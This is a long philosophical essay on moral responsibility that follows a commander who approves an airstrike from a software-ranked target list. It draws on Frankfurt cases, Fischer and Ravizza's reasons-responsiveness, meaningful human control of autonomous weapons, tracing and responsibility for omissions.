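Fischer and Ravizza think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that someone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any, so they require only one scenario for it. They think recognition is different because people can have blind spots. In *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, Cyr and Tognazzini (2024) describe someone who can see a broken promise as a reason against an act but can't see another person's pain as one.

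### Scenarios that were never open to her

Christopher Franklin objects that all these scenarios look like the alternatives that Frankfurt argued responsibility doesn't require. He argues that if the process by which Adler decides could have led to a different choice, then Adler could have chosen differently, so responsibility does require an ability to do otherwise.

Cyr and Tognazzini reply that the other scenarios are only evidence of what the actual process was like. A smoke alarm works if it would sound when there was smoke, even if it hangs in a room where nothing can burn. In the implant version, Adler can't decline. But she approved B through ordinary deliberation, and without the implant, the same deliberation might have led her to hold fire if a school bus had pulled up. If so, she was sensitive to reasons when she made the real decision. What she would have done under the implant's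 control is not evidence about this, because a different process would then have produced her approval.

Their time-travel case separates a person's capacities from her circumstances even more sharply. Zoe travels back twenty years and tries to kill her younger self, who defends herself. There is no possible scenario in which the younger Zoe lets this attacker kill her, because the attacker would then never have existed. But it would be odd if the attacker's identity took away the younger Zoe's sensitivity to reasons. Cyr and Tognazzini say it doesn't, since the same way of deciding could have led her to sacrifice herself to an enemy soldier for the good of her community.

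They also quote Fischer's later concession that responsibility requires general abilities to do otherwise, such as those Tim, the stranded driver, keeps without a car. But Fischer denies that these abilities explain why anyone is responsible. Frankfurt goes further and denies that the process has to be responsive to reasons at all. In his view, people are responsible when they wholeheartedly identify with the desires that move them. A zealot might then be fully responsible even if no fact about the targets could sway them.

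### Changing the facts around B

To apply the moderate standard to Adler, we change one fact at a time and ask whether she would see a sufficient reason not to approve B, and whether she would act on it. Suppose she has live video of each target and estimates of civilian deaths. A has the same military value as B and six expected civilian deaths, so if the estimate for B rises above six, she has sufficient reason not to approve B, even if some strike is justified. The table compares two ways she might respond.

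| Changed fact | First pattern: does she see it? | Does she act on it? | Second pattern: does she see it? | Does she act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (3 deaths expected at B) | She sees a reason, but thinks the ammunition outweighs it | No, she approves B | The same | No, she approves B |
| 10 deaths expected at B | Yes | Yes, she switches to A | Yes | Yes, she switches to A |
| 30 deaths expected at B | Yes | Yes, she switches to A | No | No |
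| A school bus stops beside B | Yes | Yes, she leaves B alone | No | No |
| The guards at B signal surrender | Yes | No, her general is waiting and she gives in | No | No |
| D appears on her screen | Version 2: yes. Version 1: she sees that D spares lives, but thinks the delay too long | Version 2: yes, she picks D. Version 1: no | No | No |

The first pattern passes the test because the reasons she recognizes make sense as a whole and she acts on several of them, although one would be enough. She still passes despite giving in to the general's impatience, which shows why the reactivity condition is so weak. If responsibility required her to act on every sufficient reason she saw, giving in would excuse her for killing people she knew were surrendering.

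The second pattern fails, even though she would act on ten deaths, because she sees that ten are too many but not that thirty are. The ticket buyer is similarly inconsistent in balking at $5 million but not at $6 million. An interview might still show that she grasps reasons. Perhaps she took 30 for a typing error, the bus for a military transport and the signal for a trick, and didn't believe that D's strike would kill nobody. Her answers would then fit together, and she would be mistaken about the facts rather than failing to grasp reasons.

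In version 1, Adler gives three lives less weight than most people would. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, this doesn't make her insensitive to reasons. They assess the pattern of reasons a person recognizes in light of that person's own values, and they don't expect anyone to recognize every reason.

The ambitious Adler of the implant version also passes. She recognized the reason to decline, since she thought the ammunition was not worth three deaths, and without the implant she would presumably have declined if approving B had threatened her promotion. An officer who clicks on the top row without reading it fails, because none of these changes would affect what she did. She may still be to blame if she had chosen to stop reading. Fischer and Ravizza trace responsibility in some cases back to an earlier choice, as PAP's defenders do with the drunken Tom.

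### Is one scenario enough?

Alfred Mele objected that acting on a reason in one scenario proves very little. His example is Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years despite his family's efforts. Fred has just missed his daughter's wedding. But he fears raging fires more than going out, so if his house had caught fire that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. Fred therefore meets the reactivity condition, and Fischer and Ravizza have to call him responsible for staying at home.

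Fischer and Ravizza accept this in *Replies* (2000). They say Fred's urge to stay inside is very strong but not irresistible, which makes him importantly different from someone whose brain a manipulator controls. They add that a person can be responsible without being blameworthy, since people are also responsible for morally neutral acts. They would not blame Fred, and they suggest that a theory of blame could consider how drastic an incentive he needed.

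Michael McKenna has raised much the same objection as Mele, and Todd and Tognazzini count him among several critics of the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) is more open to a stronger reactivity condition than he and Ravizza had been. This condition would use what he calls "spheres of responsiveness", so that a person's reaction in some remote scenario would not necessarily show that she was responsive enough. He admits that it may be hard to say exactly where the border lies.

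This later position is better for a judge. An officer might be so frightened of her superiors that she would defy them only if the target were her own daughter's school. She would see every reason in the table but act on none of them. Her willingness to defy a general for her daughter hardly shows that she could defy one for strangers, just as Fred's fear of fire doesn't show that he could have gone out for a wedding. The judge should ask how she would respond to things commanders actually encounter, such as a bus or a higher estimate.

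Two officers can need equally strong reasons to decline a strike and still differ in how much control they have. Suppose both would approve a strike unless it was expected to kill at least 200 civilians. One knows that 30 is far too many but can't bring herself to decline while her general is watching. The other doesn't care. The second officer has more control and deserves more blame. To tell them apart, the judge has to find out whether the officer was struggling to act on a reason she already accepted. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) extends Fischer and Ravizza's theory so that people can be more or less responsible, which would let the judge treat the frightened officer as partly responsible.

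### A man who can't see one person's pain

Todd and Tognazzini object to the other condition, receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. Your pain is a reason not to slap you, but nothing could make Tony recognize it as one. He can recognize other people's pain as a reason. He can see, for example, that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, and he might hold back because of it. Tony therefore seems to meet both conditions of the moderate standard. But Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him for slapping you, since he could not have seen what was wrong with it.

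Fischer and Ravizza could answer that such an odd gap breaks the pattern, so Tony isn't regularly receptive. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that her pain matters. Each answer gives the wrong result in one of the two cases, so Todd and Tognazzini look for a way to repair the theory.

They first consider the view that receptivity to one reason means being able to recognize them all. On this view Tony could not exist, but it is hard to believe that nobody could recognize some reasons and not others.

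A more modest repair limits the claim to reasons of the same type. If a friend admits he was wrong to break a promise to Jim but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would suspect he was being obstinate. Perhaps, then, anyone who can see that Jessica's pain matters can see that yours does. But the problem returns if Tony can't see that anyone's pain matters, though he is sensitive to every other type of reason. When pain is the only reason against what he does, he still can't see any reason not to do it.

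Todd and Tognazzini prefer a third repair, which adds a condition they call receptivity to the actual reason. This condition requires a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the person recognizes it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you but meets it when he slaps Jessica.

This repair could have an ugly consequence in war, because an officer who counts everyone's deaths except those of one ethnic group might claim Tony's excuse. Todd and Tognazzini stipulate that Tony has no vile motive, because some people think acting on one is enough to make a person responsible, but a bigoted officer may well have one. He is also more likely to resemble the friend who broke the promises, since he knows what a civilian death is and why it matters. A judge should want very good evidence before accepting that he was unable to see why the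 deaths of that group matter.

### The missing column

In version 3 the screen omits the civilian estimates. Suppose destroying the ammunition at B did not justify the three deaths expected there, so those deaths were a sufficient reason to decline. Adler has no gap like Tony's. She would have weighed the figure if someone had shown it to her, and she would still respond if a bus appeared on the video. She therefore meets the moderate standard as easily as she does in version 1, although she knows much less.

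Receptivity to the actual reason can distinguish the two versions, but only if we hold fixed her sources of information as well as her way of thinking. Otherwise we could imagine a better screen, and almost any ignorant person would pass. With her sources fixed, the result depends on what she could have found out in four minutes. If her staff had the estimate and would have answered a call, there is a scenario in which she asks, hears the number and sees the reason to decline. She could not have recognized that reason if nobody could have produced the number in time.

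She would also have needed a reason to ask. Kozlovski holds that reasons-responsiveness depends partly on whether a person was aware, or reasonably should have been aware, of the relevant reasons. An empty column headed "civilian deaths" would give her a clear reason to call her staff. If the designers had removed the column, an officer who had never seen one might not think to ask.

Even if she couldn't get the number, she could recognize that she didn't have it, so a judge might clear her of disregarding the three deaths but still blame her for taking the risk.

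An imaginary interview can overestimate how sensitive an officer in this position was to reasons, because asking whether three deaths would matter to her supplies a thought she may not have had. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* raises a related worry, drawing on research on autism. In several experiments, autistic people reasoned well about imaginary situations that were spelled out for them, but had more trouble when they had to come up with the possibility themselves. In one study, 44% of the autistic participants who passed a spelled-out question also passed a test of working out a story character's false belief, compared with 76% of the control group. The paper argues that some autistic people may therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for a range of their actions. That conclusion is contentious, but the weakness in the interview applies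 to everybody. A tired officer might answer all the interviewer's questions well even if she never thought to ask them herself at the time.

Many philosophers would treat Adler's missing figures as a question of knowledge rather than control. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, do this with the case of Herbert and the biased hiring system, which Kozlovski later adapted. They hold that a person is responsible for an act under a given description only if she is in a position to know that she is doing it under that description. Herbert may therefore be responsible for rejecting April, which he knew he was doing, but not for discriminating against her. In version 3, Adler similarly knows that she is approving a strike on B that may kill civilians, but she doesn't know that it is expected to kill three.

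Baum and colleagues also consider what happens when Herbert disagrees with the software. He has put April among his top three candidates, partly for her grades and work experience, but the system leaves her off its shortlist without explanation. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her, and they conclude that he isn't directly responsible for it. They recommend software that shows the reasons for its shortlist, so that he could compare them with his own.

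This conclusion would be too lenient for a commander. Suppose the software ranks A above B without giving any estimates, and Adler suspects that more people live near A. She knows she can't tell whether the ranking rests on better information than hers, and she can decline. If she approves A anyway, she is responsible for approving a strike without knowing whether it was the deadlier one. Baum and colleagues themselves allow that people can be indirectly responsible for what they do in ignorance if they did too little to stay informed.

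### Five standards and four versions

The table lists the standards from weakest to strongest. Its verdicts are based on the assumptions that the three expected deaths were a sufficient reason to decline and that Adler responds to changed facts according to the first of the two patterns above. They apply only to her approval of B.

| Standard | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
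| Weak: she would act on a sufficient reason in at least one scenario | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Moderate: she also recognizes reasons, some of them moral, in an understandable pattern | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Moderate, and she could have recognized the actual reason | Responsible, because the estimate was on her screen | Responsible for disregarding the three deaths only if she could have got the estimate | Responsible |
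| All of the above, and she would act on reasons that commanders ordinarily meet | Responsible, because she would leave B alone if a bus stopped there | The same as in the row above | Responsible |
| Strong: she would recognize and act on every sufficient reason | Not responsible, because she approved B despite one | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The second officer in version 4 changes none of these verdicts, because all five standards concern how Adler reached her own decision.

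The first two standards are too coarse for these cases because each gives the same verdict whether or not the screen shows the deaths. Under the strong standard, she is not responsible in any version, just because she did wrong. The choice is therefore between the third and fourth standards, and it matters most for officers who see what they ought to do but are too frightened to do it. Under the third, such an officer is responsible if she would find the courage to act in even one far-fetched scenario. The fourth avoids this, but the judge has to decide which reasons count as ordinary.

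Versions 1 and 2 receive the same verdicts, but the evidence in version 2 can be used both for and against Adler. To show that the cut-off misled her, her lawyer would prove that she would have waited 15 minutes for D in order to spare three lives. That proof would also make it harder to claim that she was unable to act on the three deaths at B.

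## Deciding whose decision process it was

We test whether a choice was sensitive to reasons by changing a fact and asking whether the same mechanism would have led to a different choice. So far we have taken the mechanism to be Adler's own thinking about what she saw. But the strike on B resulted from a longer process, in which staff chose the settings, software scored and ranked 12 candidates, and Adler approved one of the three on her screen. A judge who holds this whole process fixed can reach the opposite conclusion from one who holds only Adler's thinking fixed.

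### Her own deliberation or the joint process

In version 3 the screen omits the civilian estimates. Suppose the estimate for B rises from 3 deaths to 30. Adler's own deliberation passes the moderate standard, because she would weigh the number if she saw it, and she would respond to a bus if one appeared on the video. The joint process fails the standard, at least with respect to the new estimate, because the estimate stays inside the software, B still appears as an 8, and Adler approves it as before. The joint process therefore has a blind spot like Tony's.

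A well-built filter can reverse the results. Suppose the software drops any target whose expected deaths are out of proportion to its military value, updates its estimates every minute, and puts the least deadly target first. The officer on duty approves the top row without reading it. The joint process of software and officer responds to a higher estimate of deaths or a nearby hospital, but the officer's own deliberation doesn't respond to any facts about the target. If we judged her by the joint process, we would credit her with a concern for civilians that she never showed.

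Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for telling one mechanism from another. They assume that each act has one mechanism it is natural to pick out, and critics complain that the result then depends on who describes the mechanism. If Adler's mechanism is "deliberating in front of a screen that shows three deaths at B", we can never test it with a higher estimate, because a different estimate would make it a different mechanism. If her mechanism is just "making a decision", almost everybody passes the test for reasons-responsiveness. The lack of a rule does little harm when we compare deliberation with hypnosis, but it matters a great deal when software does part of the work of deciding.

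A judge doesn't need a rule if the process to examine depends on the accusation. If the charge is that Adler disregarded civilians, the judge should hold fixed her own deliberation and her sources of information, since the charge is about what she did with what she could learn. If the question is whether people had proper control over the strike, the judge should examine the joint process. A failure there is a reason to examine the decisions of whoever built the process and chose its settings, but it neither condemns nor excuses Adler.

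### Making the whole system respond to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) chose the joint process in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the policy debate about autonomous weapons, where it stands for the principle that people should stay in control of, and responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. Nearly everyone in that debate accepted the principle, but nobody had said in detail what it required. Having a person in the loop was not enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light came on. The paper extends Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for guidance control from one person's mind to a system of people, machines and institutions.

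Reasons-responsiveness became the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own became the tracing condition. Under this condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may justly hold her responsible for its effects.

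The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Adler's software might similarly identify B correctly as an ammunition store, but only because trucks are parked outside. It would then have classified a food warehouse with trucks outside the same way. Its success on the night would not show that it tracked anything relevant.

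People's beliefs must track the facts, and what the system does must track people's moral reasons. A failure at any point in the system can defeat both, so examining the commander or the software alone isn't enough. At Minab, the beliefs of the analyst who reportedly flagged the school tracked the facts, but the target list did not.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) apply the idea to cars and count roads, traffic rules and legal institutions as parts of the driving system. People can therefore improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't safely deal with cyclists may still be under control if the city gives the car a separate lane. An army could likewise restrict a weak targeting system to areas without civilians. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation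 of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) finds it striking that one recent framework for autonomous weapons includes no human besides the operator. A judge who followed that framework would consider Adler but not whoever chose the length of her list.

### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

On the question of whose reasons a system should track, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway, for an unlawful attack that gives her a military advantage. They say the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad.

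Veluwenkamp (2022) objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that this condition is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain together with a desire to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, such as the fact that it will rain. Someone who carries an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

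Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which underlies the tracking condition, is about them. Fischer and Ravizza want to explain why an addict with irresistible urges is not responsible for taking a drug. She acts on a motivating reason, since she wants the drug and believes taking it will satisfy her. But she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would have control.

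A strike based on a mistake shows the difference. If the officials' accounts of Minab are right, the people who approved the target meant to hit part of a naval base. A process that carried out their intention would have tracked their motivating reasons perfectly and still destroyed a school. The fact that children were inside was a normative reason against the strike, but nothing in the process responded to it.

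Kozlovski replies that a machine should sometimes follow bad reasons. If a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, it is not obvious that the car should refuse. The reply has some force for cars, because adults are entitled to make bad decisions about their own lives. It has much less force for strike lists, because following a commander's bad reasons would kill other people.

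Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that everyone has the same moral reasons. On such a theory, if the deaths at B are a reason against the strike, they are a reason for Adler, the engineer and the general alike. On Veluwenkamp's reading, we may then find that the system tracked those reasons, or failed to, without learning which of the three is responsible. Veluwenkamp therefore prefers to use tracking only to assess the system and tracing alone to determine who is responsible. The case of the commander with the unlawful weapon supports this division. On the normative reading her weapon fails to track, yet she is plainly to blame because she understood the weapon and chose to use it.

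### When reasons don't pick a winner

Even a system that tracked every good reason might not determine which option to rank first. Kozlovski calls this problem reasons underdetermination. Sometimes neither of two options is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. Joseph Raz's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinetist. A slightly higher salary in law usually wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the two careers were exactly equal.

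Suppose one of the eight candidates below D is a bridge, E, which the ammunition has to cross. Destroying E would kill nobody directly, but it would cut a village off from its hospital for a month. Reasonable officers might choose either E or B, and repairing the bridge a day sooner would not change many minds. The software must still rank one above the other, which it can do only if somebody has decided how many days without a hospital count as much as one death, or if its training has produced such a rate without anyone choosing it.

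Kozlovski's own military example is an officer who must respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. We could assign numbers to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate the ideal punishment, but we would be inventing the numbers. Kozlovski makes the same complaint about a scheme from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, which orders reasons by how closely they influence what a machine does. For example, a driver's wish to turn right is a closer reason than society's interest in safe roads. Kozlovski argues that ordering all reasons this way may require a unit of measurement that does not exist.

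Philosophers disagree about how to choose when reasons don't settle which option is better. Some think "better" is vague in these cases, and that we should pick one acceptable way of making it precise and apply that. Ruth Chang thinks a person can give herself a reason to choose an option by committing to it, so that the choice helps make her who she is. An engineer can make "better" precise on Adler's behalf, but only Adler can commit herself to an option.

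For strikes, the first approach seems better. People who live near a possible target have an interest in rules that don't change with the officer on duty, and an army can set as policy how many days without a hospital count as much as one death. But someone with authority has to set that number knowingly, because an engineer who picks one to make the software run settles a moral question that nobody asked him to settle.

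Underdetermination matters less for blame than for ownership. If B and E were both acceptable, nobody can blame Adler for striking B rather than E, whoever broke the tie. But the preference for B was not hers, because she didn't know there was a choice to make. Telling her which factor favoured B won't help her much. Kozlovski imagines software that recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another and cites the patient's age. The doctor still can't justify the choice, because other factors favoured the second patient and she doesn't know how the software weighed them against age. Some theorists think software should make no recommendation in such cases. That would protect the user's judgment, but if the cases are common, the software would often be useless. Showing B and E together, marked as a close call, would be a reasonable compromise if the commander had time to consider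 both.

### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition applies to the person who acts. The tracing condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, so an engineer could satisfy it even if Adler did not own the decision process. To decide whether the process was hers, a judge has to use Fischer and Ravizza's original condition.

On Fischer's account, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must come to believe that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise, blame or resent her for those effects. These beliefs must be based on her evidence in an appropriate way. People normally acquire them as they grow up, so Adler made ordinary deliberation her own long before she joined the army. The condition is historical, because it depends on how she came to be as she is, and subjective,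 because it depends on how she sees herself.

Ownership can explain why Adler wouldn't be responsible for what the implant made her do, which sensitivity to reasons can't. The implant might respond to reasons very well and make her approve only justified strikes, but she never took responsibility for it. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer says much the same about Plum, whose decisions somebody manipulates directly, but allows that Plum might be responsible if someone had only designed him at the beginning of his life and then left him alone.

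Software that ranks targets doesn't take over Adler's mind, so her approval of B comes from a mechanism she owns, whether she has used the system for years or got it yesterday. But she may not own the practice of deciding from its lists. A commander who trained on the system has seen it make mistakes, knows that it hides most candidates, and knows that people will hold her responsible for what she approves from it. She has taken responsibility for working this way. A commander who got the system yesterday may have none of this evidence.

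But the newcomer can't disown the decision just because the system is new. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that if you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you can't blame the coin, because you know that the method is random. Similarly, a commander who knows that she doesn't understand her software can't blame it if she relies on it anyway. An officer has a stronger excuse if her instructors told her that the screen shows every feasible target. She took responsibility for choosing from a complete list, but the list she was given was incomplete.

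The subjective part of the condition is harder to defend. Mele describes Phil, who has come to believe that nobody is ever morally responsible but still cares about other people and acts on that concern. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that Phil is not a fair target for resentment, because he doesn't see his actions as an exercise of freedom. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and becomes passive about where the boat goes. They admit that this is among the most contentious parts of their view.

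Excusing commanders who don't see a decision as their own would be dangerous. An officer who sincerely believed that "the machine decides" would escape blame, even with a working decline button in front of him. Unlike a sailor with a broken rudder, this officer has control. A judge should therefore ask whether he had good evidence that the choice was his, and not let him off for refusing to accept it. His attitude still matters to whoever trains him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a legal duty to take responsibility may achieve little if commanders don't feel that the system's actions are theirs.

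### Values built into the ranking

Even if Adler has trained for years and fully accepts that people will blame her for what she approves, Zeiser thinks the decision may not be properly hers. The same problem can arise for Susan, a recruiter who wants a balance of men and women, values team spirit and is wary of workaholics. If she read every application herself, her choice would express these values. Instead, software ranks the applicants, and she can't tell how it weighs experience against education or whether it considers diversity at all. If she follows the ranking, her choice rests partly on values she has not endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap.

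A lucky match between the software's values and the user's does not make the software's weighing the user's own. In version 1, Adler would have thought the delay for D too long, so the ranking agreed with her and the display cut-off made no difference to her choice. By Frankfurt's argument, she therefore can't use the cut-off as an excuse. But she didn't know that the software had weighed three lives against 15 minutes, so on Zeiser's view that weighing does not express her judgment.

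Zeiser considers three remedies. Designers could make the software's built-in values clear enough for users to endorse or reject, let users adjust them, or build software that only describes and leaves the weighing to people. Each has limits. An image highlighting the areas that influenced a model's output doesn't tell a doctor whether they should have influenced it. Software that recommends a treatment by predicting what other doctors would prescribe also presupposes values, but users can't easily identify them and so can't easily endorse them. Even a description reflects someone's choice of how certain to be. The second remedy is the most promising for Adler, because she could decide how much weight the software gives to delay before the operation, when she has more than four minutes.

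One reply is that commanders have always relied on other people's value judgments. A staff officer who briefs three targets has also weighed delay against deaths. Zeiser accepts that people can't avoid relying on others in this way, but answers that developers of machine-learning systems sometimes make such choices by intuition rather than by a formal method. The gap is wider if nobody can explain the software's choices as a staff officer could explain his.

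*The Decision No One Authored*, an essay on a personal website, objects that attributability is the wrong diagnosis, because the recruiter's firm can name her and so the decision already has an owner. The essay argues that her judgment about the values that framed the decision is missing, and calls the result an answerability gap. It warns that holding someone responsible without that judgment comes close to scapegoating her. The disagreement is mostly about the word "attributable", which the essay uses to mean that we can connect an outcome to a person, and Zeiser uses to mean that the decision expresses that person's values. Both would say that Adler's name on the approval doesn't show that she weighed D's delay.

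*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* fills the gap more radically, by arguing that the systems themselves can deserve blame. Even if Adler's software deserved blame, that would not reduce her share, since two people can both be to blame for the same strike, and a judge would still have to find out what she did.

### Responsibility that goes back to an earlier choice

Adler may be responsible for the short list even if she could do nothing about it on the night. Philosophers call this tracing. Like the drunken Tom, a driver too drunk to control her car is to blame for a crash because she chose to drink. If somebody had drugged her tea instead, she would have been just as incapable but not to blame. Fischer and Ravizza use such pairs to argue that responsibility depends on history, since the two drivers differ only in how they became unfit to drive. Michael Bratman replied that the pairs show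 this only for people who have lost control. Fischer and Ravizza grant that the cases aren't decisive, but think it would be odd if history mattered only for such people.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to several people and machines. Airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these systems in an emergency. Van den Hoven holds that a pilot should find out beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to. If he could have checked but didn't, he may be responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. Designers have a matching duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, a commander should find out before an operation whether her screen hides candidates and whether she can call them up.

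Responsibility can also trace back to someone else. In one example, a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and says they will all die if he refuses. Frances Kamm holds that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, because he created the choice. Whoever decided that commanders should see only three targets also shaped a choice for others, though without the captain's malice and without forcing anyone to approve a strike.

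The table applies tracing to version 2, in which Adler would have chosen D if she had seen it.

| What happened earlier | Does responsibility for hiding D trace back to Adler? |
|---|---|
| She set the display to three rows, knowing that slower but less deadly strikes often ranked fourth or fifth | Yes |
| She accepted the system knowing that it hid candidates, and never asked for a way to see them | Yes, if asking would probably have got her one |
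| She set the display to three rows because engineers had assured her that the least deadly targets always came first | No, unless she had reason to doubt them. It may trace back to the engineers |
| Her general ordered her to use the system after she had objected to the short list | No. It traces back to the general |

None of these answers settles whether she was right to approve B once she had the list. If she could have declined, she made that decision on the night, and a judge can assess it without examining what came before.

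### How far back a judge can go

The drunk driver is to blame because she could foresee that she might hurt someone, even though she couldn't know whom. The best standard for Adler likewise requires that she could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, in which a short list hides a less deadly target from an officer who would have chosen it. Requiring that she could have foreseen D itself would be too strict, because nobody setting up a screen last month could know which aircraft would be 15 minutes away tonight. It would be too loose to require only that she could have foreseen something going wrong, since that is possible with any setting on any machine.

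Even when the harm was foreseeable, the officer's earlier choice may deserve less blame than the later act would have if she had done it knowingly. An officer who sees D and strikes B anyway decides to let three people die to save 15 minutes, whereas one who never saw D because she carelessly set her display to three rows made no such decision. Tracing makes her responsible for her carelessness and its results, but it doesn't show that she was indifferent to the deaths.

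She also can't check everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a pilot has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and that he may be blameless if one of them failed. The engineer in turn trusted the people who wrote the requirements. A judge who traces responsibility back through these people will sometimes find that knowledge and responsibility belonged to different people. Programmers may understand a system's limits but assume commanders will allow for them, while commanders accept responsibility for using the system but overestimate its abilities because nobody trained them properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that in such a case no individual satisfies the tracing condition, arguably leaving a gap in responsibility.

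Minab may not be such a gap, although the analyst who knew about the school didn't approve the strike and the people who approved it didn't know. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. If so, they could foresee that some building on the list might no longer match its label, and responsibility for the attack may trace back to the decision to bypass the warnings, even though none of them had heard of the school.

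## Judging what was not done and what would have happened anyway

Someone who blames Adler may blame her for striking B, for failing to strike D, or for the deaths of civilians. She can have a good answer to one of these accusations and none to the others. Striking B was an act, so Frankfurt's argument applies to it directly. Failing to strike D was an omission, and many philosophers who agree with Frankfurt that people can be responsible for acts they couldn't avoid have been reluctant to say the same about omissions.

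### The drowning child

In Fischer and Ravizza's case Sharks, John sees a child drowning as he walks along a beach. He believes he could easily save the child but is too lazy to try, and the child drowns. John doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer and Ravizza think he isn't responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be to blame for not trying.

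This is puzzling if we accept Frankfurt's verdict on Jones. Black removed Jones's alternatives without doing anything, and seems to make no difference to Jones's responsibility. The sharks didn't do anything to John either, but their presence does seem to excuse him. Perhaps people need alternatives to be responsible for what they fail to do, but not for what they do.

Sloth, a case Frankfurt suggested in 1994, is a problem for this simple rule. There are no sharks, but an observer is monitoring John's thoughts. If John had seriously considered a rescue, the observer would have given him an irresistible urge to stay where he was. John never considers it. He could not have saved the child, but here Fischer and Ravizza think he can be responsible for not doing so. In Penned-in Sharks, which falls between the two cases, an observer would release sharks from a pen if John jumped in.

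Swenson (2016) uses these cases to argue against Frankfurt's conclusion in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*. The argument ends with a case called Hero, in which John does rescue the child, but an observer would have made him do it if he had seriously considered walking on.

1. In Sharks, John is not responsible for failing to save the child.
2. If he is not responsible in Sharks, he is not responsible in Penned-in Sharks.
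3. If he is not responsible in Penned-in Sharks, he is not responsible in Sloth.
4. If he is not responsible for failing to save the child in Sloth, he is not responsible for saving the child in Hero.
5. So he is not responsible for saving the child in Hero.

Hero has the same structure as the story of Black and Jones, so if the argument works, Jones isn't responsible either. Frankfurt's followers have to find a step where something morally important changes. Swenson thinks their own view of Black prevents them from finding one. They say Black is irrelevant because he only made Jones's act inevitable and did nothing to bring it about. But the sharks and the observers also did nothing to bring about what John did.

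### Where the cases might differ

Fischer and Ravizza reject the step from Sharks to Penned-in Sharks. They call John's failure a complex omission because it involves both how he moved his body and what resulted. (A simple omission, such as not raising one's hand, involves only the body.) John is responsible for a complex omission only if the result was sensitive to how he moved. To test this, they imagine him moving differently but leave out any "triggering event" that did not actually occur. A triggering event is one that would have started a chain of causes leading to the same result, such as opening the pen. With the pen shut, John could have saved the child, so he is responsible in Penned-in Sharks. In Sharks the animals are already loose and the child would have drowned however John moved, so he is not responsible.

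But the loose sharks would have had to notice John before they attacked, and their noticing him looks like a triggering event too. Fischer and Ravizza reply that John's jump would have led the sharks to notice him, so their noticing would not have started anything. Swenson answers that John's jump would also have led the observer to notice him and open the pen. Jeremy Byrd suggests leaving out only the choices of rational agents, which would distinguish the observer from the sharks. Swenson objects with a variant of Sloth in which an unsuspected phobia of water, rather than an observer, would have given John the irresistible urge. It is hard to believe that the phobia would excuse John if the observer does not.

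Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, also criticizes the guidance-control account of simple omissions. In one case, you decide not to scratch your head, unaware that steel bars around your arm would have stopped you. You aren't responsible for not scratching it, but the account implies that you could be, because your arm stayed still as a result of a decision that was sensitive to reasons. In another case, a mad scientist makes your arm flail about once you have decided not to scratch, and you know he will stop as soon as you intend to scratch. You don't control the flailing, but you are still responsible for not scratching. So what your body was doing, and why, is a poor guide to whether you are responsible for an omission.

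In another of Clarke's cases, the sharks are loose, but a marine biologist would have kept John safe if he had jumped in. John could have saved the child, so the sharks don't excuse him. Clarke argues that if we ignore the observer who would have opened the pen, we should ignore the biologist too, and then the account wrongly clears John.

Clarke proposes instead that a person is responsible for not doing something only if he would have been able to do it had he intended to. John fails this condition in Sharks and Penned-in Sharks but meets it in Sloth, where the observer would have acted before John formed any intention to help. Clarke therefore rejects the step from Penned-in Sharks to Sloth.

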